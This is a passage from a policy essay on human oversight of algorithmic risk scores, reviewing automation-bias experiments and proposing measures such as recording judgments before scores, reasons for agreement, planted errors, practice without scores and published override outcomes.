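The professionals followed the two systems at the same low rate. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the AI's bias influenced them. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

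The payment scheme may explain part of this. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 92% against 85%), and most participants would have earned more by following whichever AI they were given. The experiment therefore gave people a financial incentive to discriminate, like the one a profit-seeking employer might have.

Green's demand for testing is more convincing than the general claim that people can't oversee algorithms, since Allegheny County's screeners did correct many wrong scores. But the injury figures from the Colorado trial suggest that officials deciding without a score are not always a safe fallback. An agency should therefore compare staff who have the score with staff who don't, instead of holding only the tool to a standard. Some testing also has to continue after adoption, because a short experiment can't show how staff will behave after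 three years.

### Recording a judgment before the score

Agencies usually show officials the score before asking for their judgment. In Catalonia's prisons, officials see a risk estimate from the RisCanvi system and then confirm or modify it. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) imitated this arrangement in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asking 150 laypeople to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements. In one of the three cases, a supposed AI contradicted the witness statements.

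Of the people who gave their own verdict before seeing the AI's wrong advice, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the advice first. But when the first group then saw the advice and could confirm or change their verdict, their accuracy fell to 43.2%. The other group scored 34.2% at the same step, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's verdict, while 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. The advice seems to have made people doubt a correct judgment.

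Other results are also mixed. An early experiment with 199 people, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), found that such devices, known as cognitive forcing, made people less likely to accept wrong advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) pointed out that they also made people less likely to accept correct advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a test with 373 people in which none of three forcing devices reduced the bias. The participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, a task close to those of courts and police.

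An agency still has good reason to record an official's judgment before they see the score, because the record helps show whether an official who followed the score agreed with it or deferred to it. The record also changes the risks of departing from the score. An official who overrides it can show that they reached their view independently, and mock jurors were kinder to radiologists who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. If an official drops a sound first judgment, the record will show that too. Some officials will protect themselves by writing something vague, so the form should ask for a definite provisional decision.

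The software must not have access to that decision either. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of doctors working with an AI system, researchers instructed the system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. The transcripts suggested that it sometimes failed to do so. A doctor's answer can't sway a points formula, but it might sway newer tools.

### Giving reasons for following the score

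A rule that requires reasons only for overrides, as Poland's did, discourages overrides even if nobody reads the reasons, because writing them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements. The arithmetic is simple. Take the earlier official who loses 10 by wrongly departing from a score and 5 by wrongly following it, and so overrides only when *p*, the chance that the score is wrong, exceeds 67%. Suppose that writing a reason costs 1. If only overrides need a reason, the official overrides when

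(1 − *p*) × 10 + 1 < *p* × 5

which raises the threshold to 73%. If both choices need a reason, the 1 appears on both sides and the threshold returns to 67%. The rule removes the difference in effort, but the difference in blame remains.

Explaining every decision also takes a lot of time. A Polish clerk with 234 unemployed people would spend nearly eight hours on two-minute explanations, and would soon be pasting in the same sentence. In a quicker version, the software would pick one case in ten at random, before the clerk decides, and require a reason whichever way the decision goes. That would take about 47 minutes. But overrides in the other cases would have no written reasons, which a court or regulator may want. A tick-box list of grounds for following or overriding the score, with room for a sentence, might be a tolerable compromise. Direct evidence from courts and agencies on any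 of these versions is lacking.

### Showing a prediction without a recommendation

If the screen shows only a prediction, an official has no formal recommendation to override. This could matter because, in the model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), people measure losses against the recommendation, and departing from it may bring an audit or a backlash. The model implies that a system should withhold its recommendation when its predictions are least certain.

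Recent medical experiments suggest that withholding recommendations can lead to worse decisions. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested 35 emergency care providers. They made better decisions about life-saving treatment when given both information and a recommendation, but an AI summary alone made no significant difference.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared three kinds of advice. The odds of a good decision were 1.69 times those of unaided clinicians when the AI recommended a treatment, 1.08 times when it listed options to consider and 0.81 times when it listed options to avoid. The type of advice mattered (p = 0.002), but the improvement over unaided clinicians was not statistically significant even when the AI recommended a treatment (p = 0.077). Clinicians given a recommended treatment also did better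 than they would have by always following it, so they still rejected some poor recommendations.

These recommendations gave clinicians information about the patient's treatment. A bail recommendation usually adds only a cut-off to the prediction, so a judge who already has the prediction loses less information without the recommendation. But the judge also loses a recommendation to point to if the decision is criticized. In Kentucky, removing the recommendation might have brought back money bail. If an agency shows only a number, staff may invent their own cut-off or not know what to do with the number, like the Douglas County team with a score of 12.

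### Opening the records behind the score

Allegheny County's screeners could make up for a software fault partly because they could open the family's file. Such access makes it easier to override a score and gives screeners a reason for doing so. *AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task unaided. A list of the facts behind a score, each linked to its source, could meet that condition, but an explanation of how the formula works probably would not.

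General reassurance about a tool seems to do little. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions in which 48 participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations of its fairness and 56.6% of the time with them, no clear difference. These rates include agreement with both right and wrong advice, so participants could have become somewhat better at choosing which advice to accept without the rates showing it.

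Records help only if they are accurate and staff have time to read them. When a record is wrong, as it was for the patient whose file included her dogs' prescriptions, the person it describes is often the best person to catch the error.

### Protecting a reasoned override

A legislature could go further by barring discipline or lawsuits against anyone merely for departing from a score, if that person wrote down a reason specific to the case at the time. In the example above, reducing the penalty for a wrong override from 10 to 5 would lower the threshold from 67% to 50%, so the official would override whenever the score was more likely wrong than right.

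Evidence for such a rule is indirect. Legal protection alone might not change much, judging by the modest effect of immunity in US military hospitals. It would add nothing for judges, who already have immunity, and a state law could not stop a federal drug investigation.

A legal right to override a score also won't help reviewers much if their manager dislikes overrides. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) lists organisational protection among the things reviewers need, and calls arrangements that only look like control "fictional human oversight". In the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

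Legal protection for overrides could also cover bad ones. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals departed from the fair AI partly to suit their preferences about gender and nationality, and someone who prefers male applicants can usually write down another reason. But participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An agency could name acceptable grounds, such as a factual error in the record, an important fact the score leaves out, or a legal aim it doesn't measure. The law could then protect overrides made on those grounds, unless they discriminate.

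### Planting known errors

An agency can plant wrong scores to learn whether its reviewers notice them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a precedent in American laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples or face sanctions. The paper found no published test of this kind for the people at AI companies who review what automated monitors flag.

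Researchers have tested radiologists in much the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings swayed inexperienced readers but did not change the ratings of very experienced ones.

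Suppose an agency wants to tell a reviewer who catches 50% of wrong scores from one who catches 20%. It plants *n* wrong scores and sets a pass mark. If a reviewer catches each error with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of catching exactly *k* is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from *n*. Adding up these chances above and below the pass mark gives the risk of each mistake:

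| Planted errors | Pass mark | Chance that the 20% reviewer passes | Chance that the 50% reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 12% | 17% |
| 20 | 7 | 9% | 6% |
| 28 | 10 | 4% | 4% |

Twenty-eight is the smallest number of planted errors that keeps both risks below 5%. Comparing two reviewers directly takes about 39 each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

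A reviewer who rejects every score would pass all these tests. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, therefore insist on also counting false alarms, the correct scores that a reviewer overrides. Suppose the agency mixes the 28 wrong scores with 100 correct ones, and the reviewer overrides 14 of the wrong scores and 10 of the correct ones. The override rates are 0.5 and 0.1, a difference of 0.4 with a margin of error of about 0.19. That is enough to show that the reviewer is doing something useful, but not to detect a small decline from one year to the next.

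Planted errors also discourage officials from following a score without thinking, because they now face consequences for following a wrong one. If that raises the official's penalty for wrongly following from 5 to 10, the threshold again falls from 67% to 50%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests a cruder check, comparing how often people override a machine with how often it is known to err. This would catch someone who never overrides, but not someone who overrides at random.

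The test has to be safe, so an agency could use altered copies of closed cases, or stop a planted case before anyone acts on it. The test measures only the kind of error that the agency plants. An agency can easily delete three earlier investigations from a score's inputs, which tests whether a screener reads the file. Planting a correctly calculated score that is misleading about a particular family is much harder, because nobody can be sure in advance which scores those are.

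### Practising without the score

People who pass such a test today may fail it in five years. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors' detection rate in procedures done without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or effort may account for some of the fall.

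A better tool can make this problem worse, because it gives an organisation less reason to pay for practice. In Gan and Gan's simulation, staff with the best automated checker catch 99.3% of errors while it works but only 21.5% when it first fails. With the weakest checker, they catch 86.8% and 75.0%. These figures come from a model with chosen assumptions, not from a workplace, but they show why good results with a tool are weak evidence of what staff can do without it.

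Some regulators already require practice. An American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before returning to duty.

It is less certain that officials who consult risk scores lose skill in the same way. An endoscopist soon learns whether a growth was an adenoma, while a bail judge gets little useful feedback and may have had less skill to lose. Newer hotline workers' decisions matched the score more closely, which is suggestive but doesn't show that anyone's judgment got worse. Spatola proposes testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, which would help settle the question.

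An agency could also hide the score in a random 5% of cases. Staff would keep practising making decisions without it, and the hidden cases would give the agency a permanent comparison group like the one in Dane County. A strict duty to consult might forbid this, so the legislature would have to allow it. Hiding the score also raises an ethical problem if the score protects people, since some children would go without that protection. The agency could limit this harm by revealing the score once staff had recorded a provisional decision, but it could then no longer compare final outcomes with and without the score.

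### Publishing overrides with their outcomes

Published figures on agreement can mislead badly. Virginia's, for example, count a disregarded recommendation as concurrence. Useful figures would show, for each range of scores, how often staff followed the result, how often they overrode it in each direction, and what happened afterwards. Green also wants agencies to check overrides for racial disparities. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they had no feedback on whether their own decisions or the AI's were right, and these figures could give them some.

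What an agency leaves out of its reports affects how much an official risks by overriding a score. If it reports outcomes only for overrides, crimes by released defendants will count against the use of judgment, while the harm done by following wrong scores goes unreported. The agency should report outcomes both for overrides and for decisions that followed the score. Even then, naming individual judges would be risky, because elections already affect bail decisions. Publishing figures for a whole court or office, and giving individuals their own results privately, would put less pressure on each decision.

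The selective labels problem will always leave gaps in these outcomes, but results from planted errors and from cases with hidden scores can fill some of them. Under Green's proposal, an elected body would already have approved the tool based on the agency's predictions about its staff. That body could use these figures to decide whether to renew its approval.
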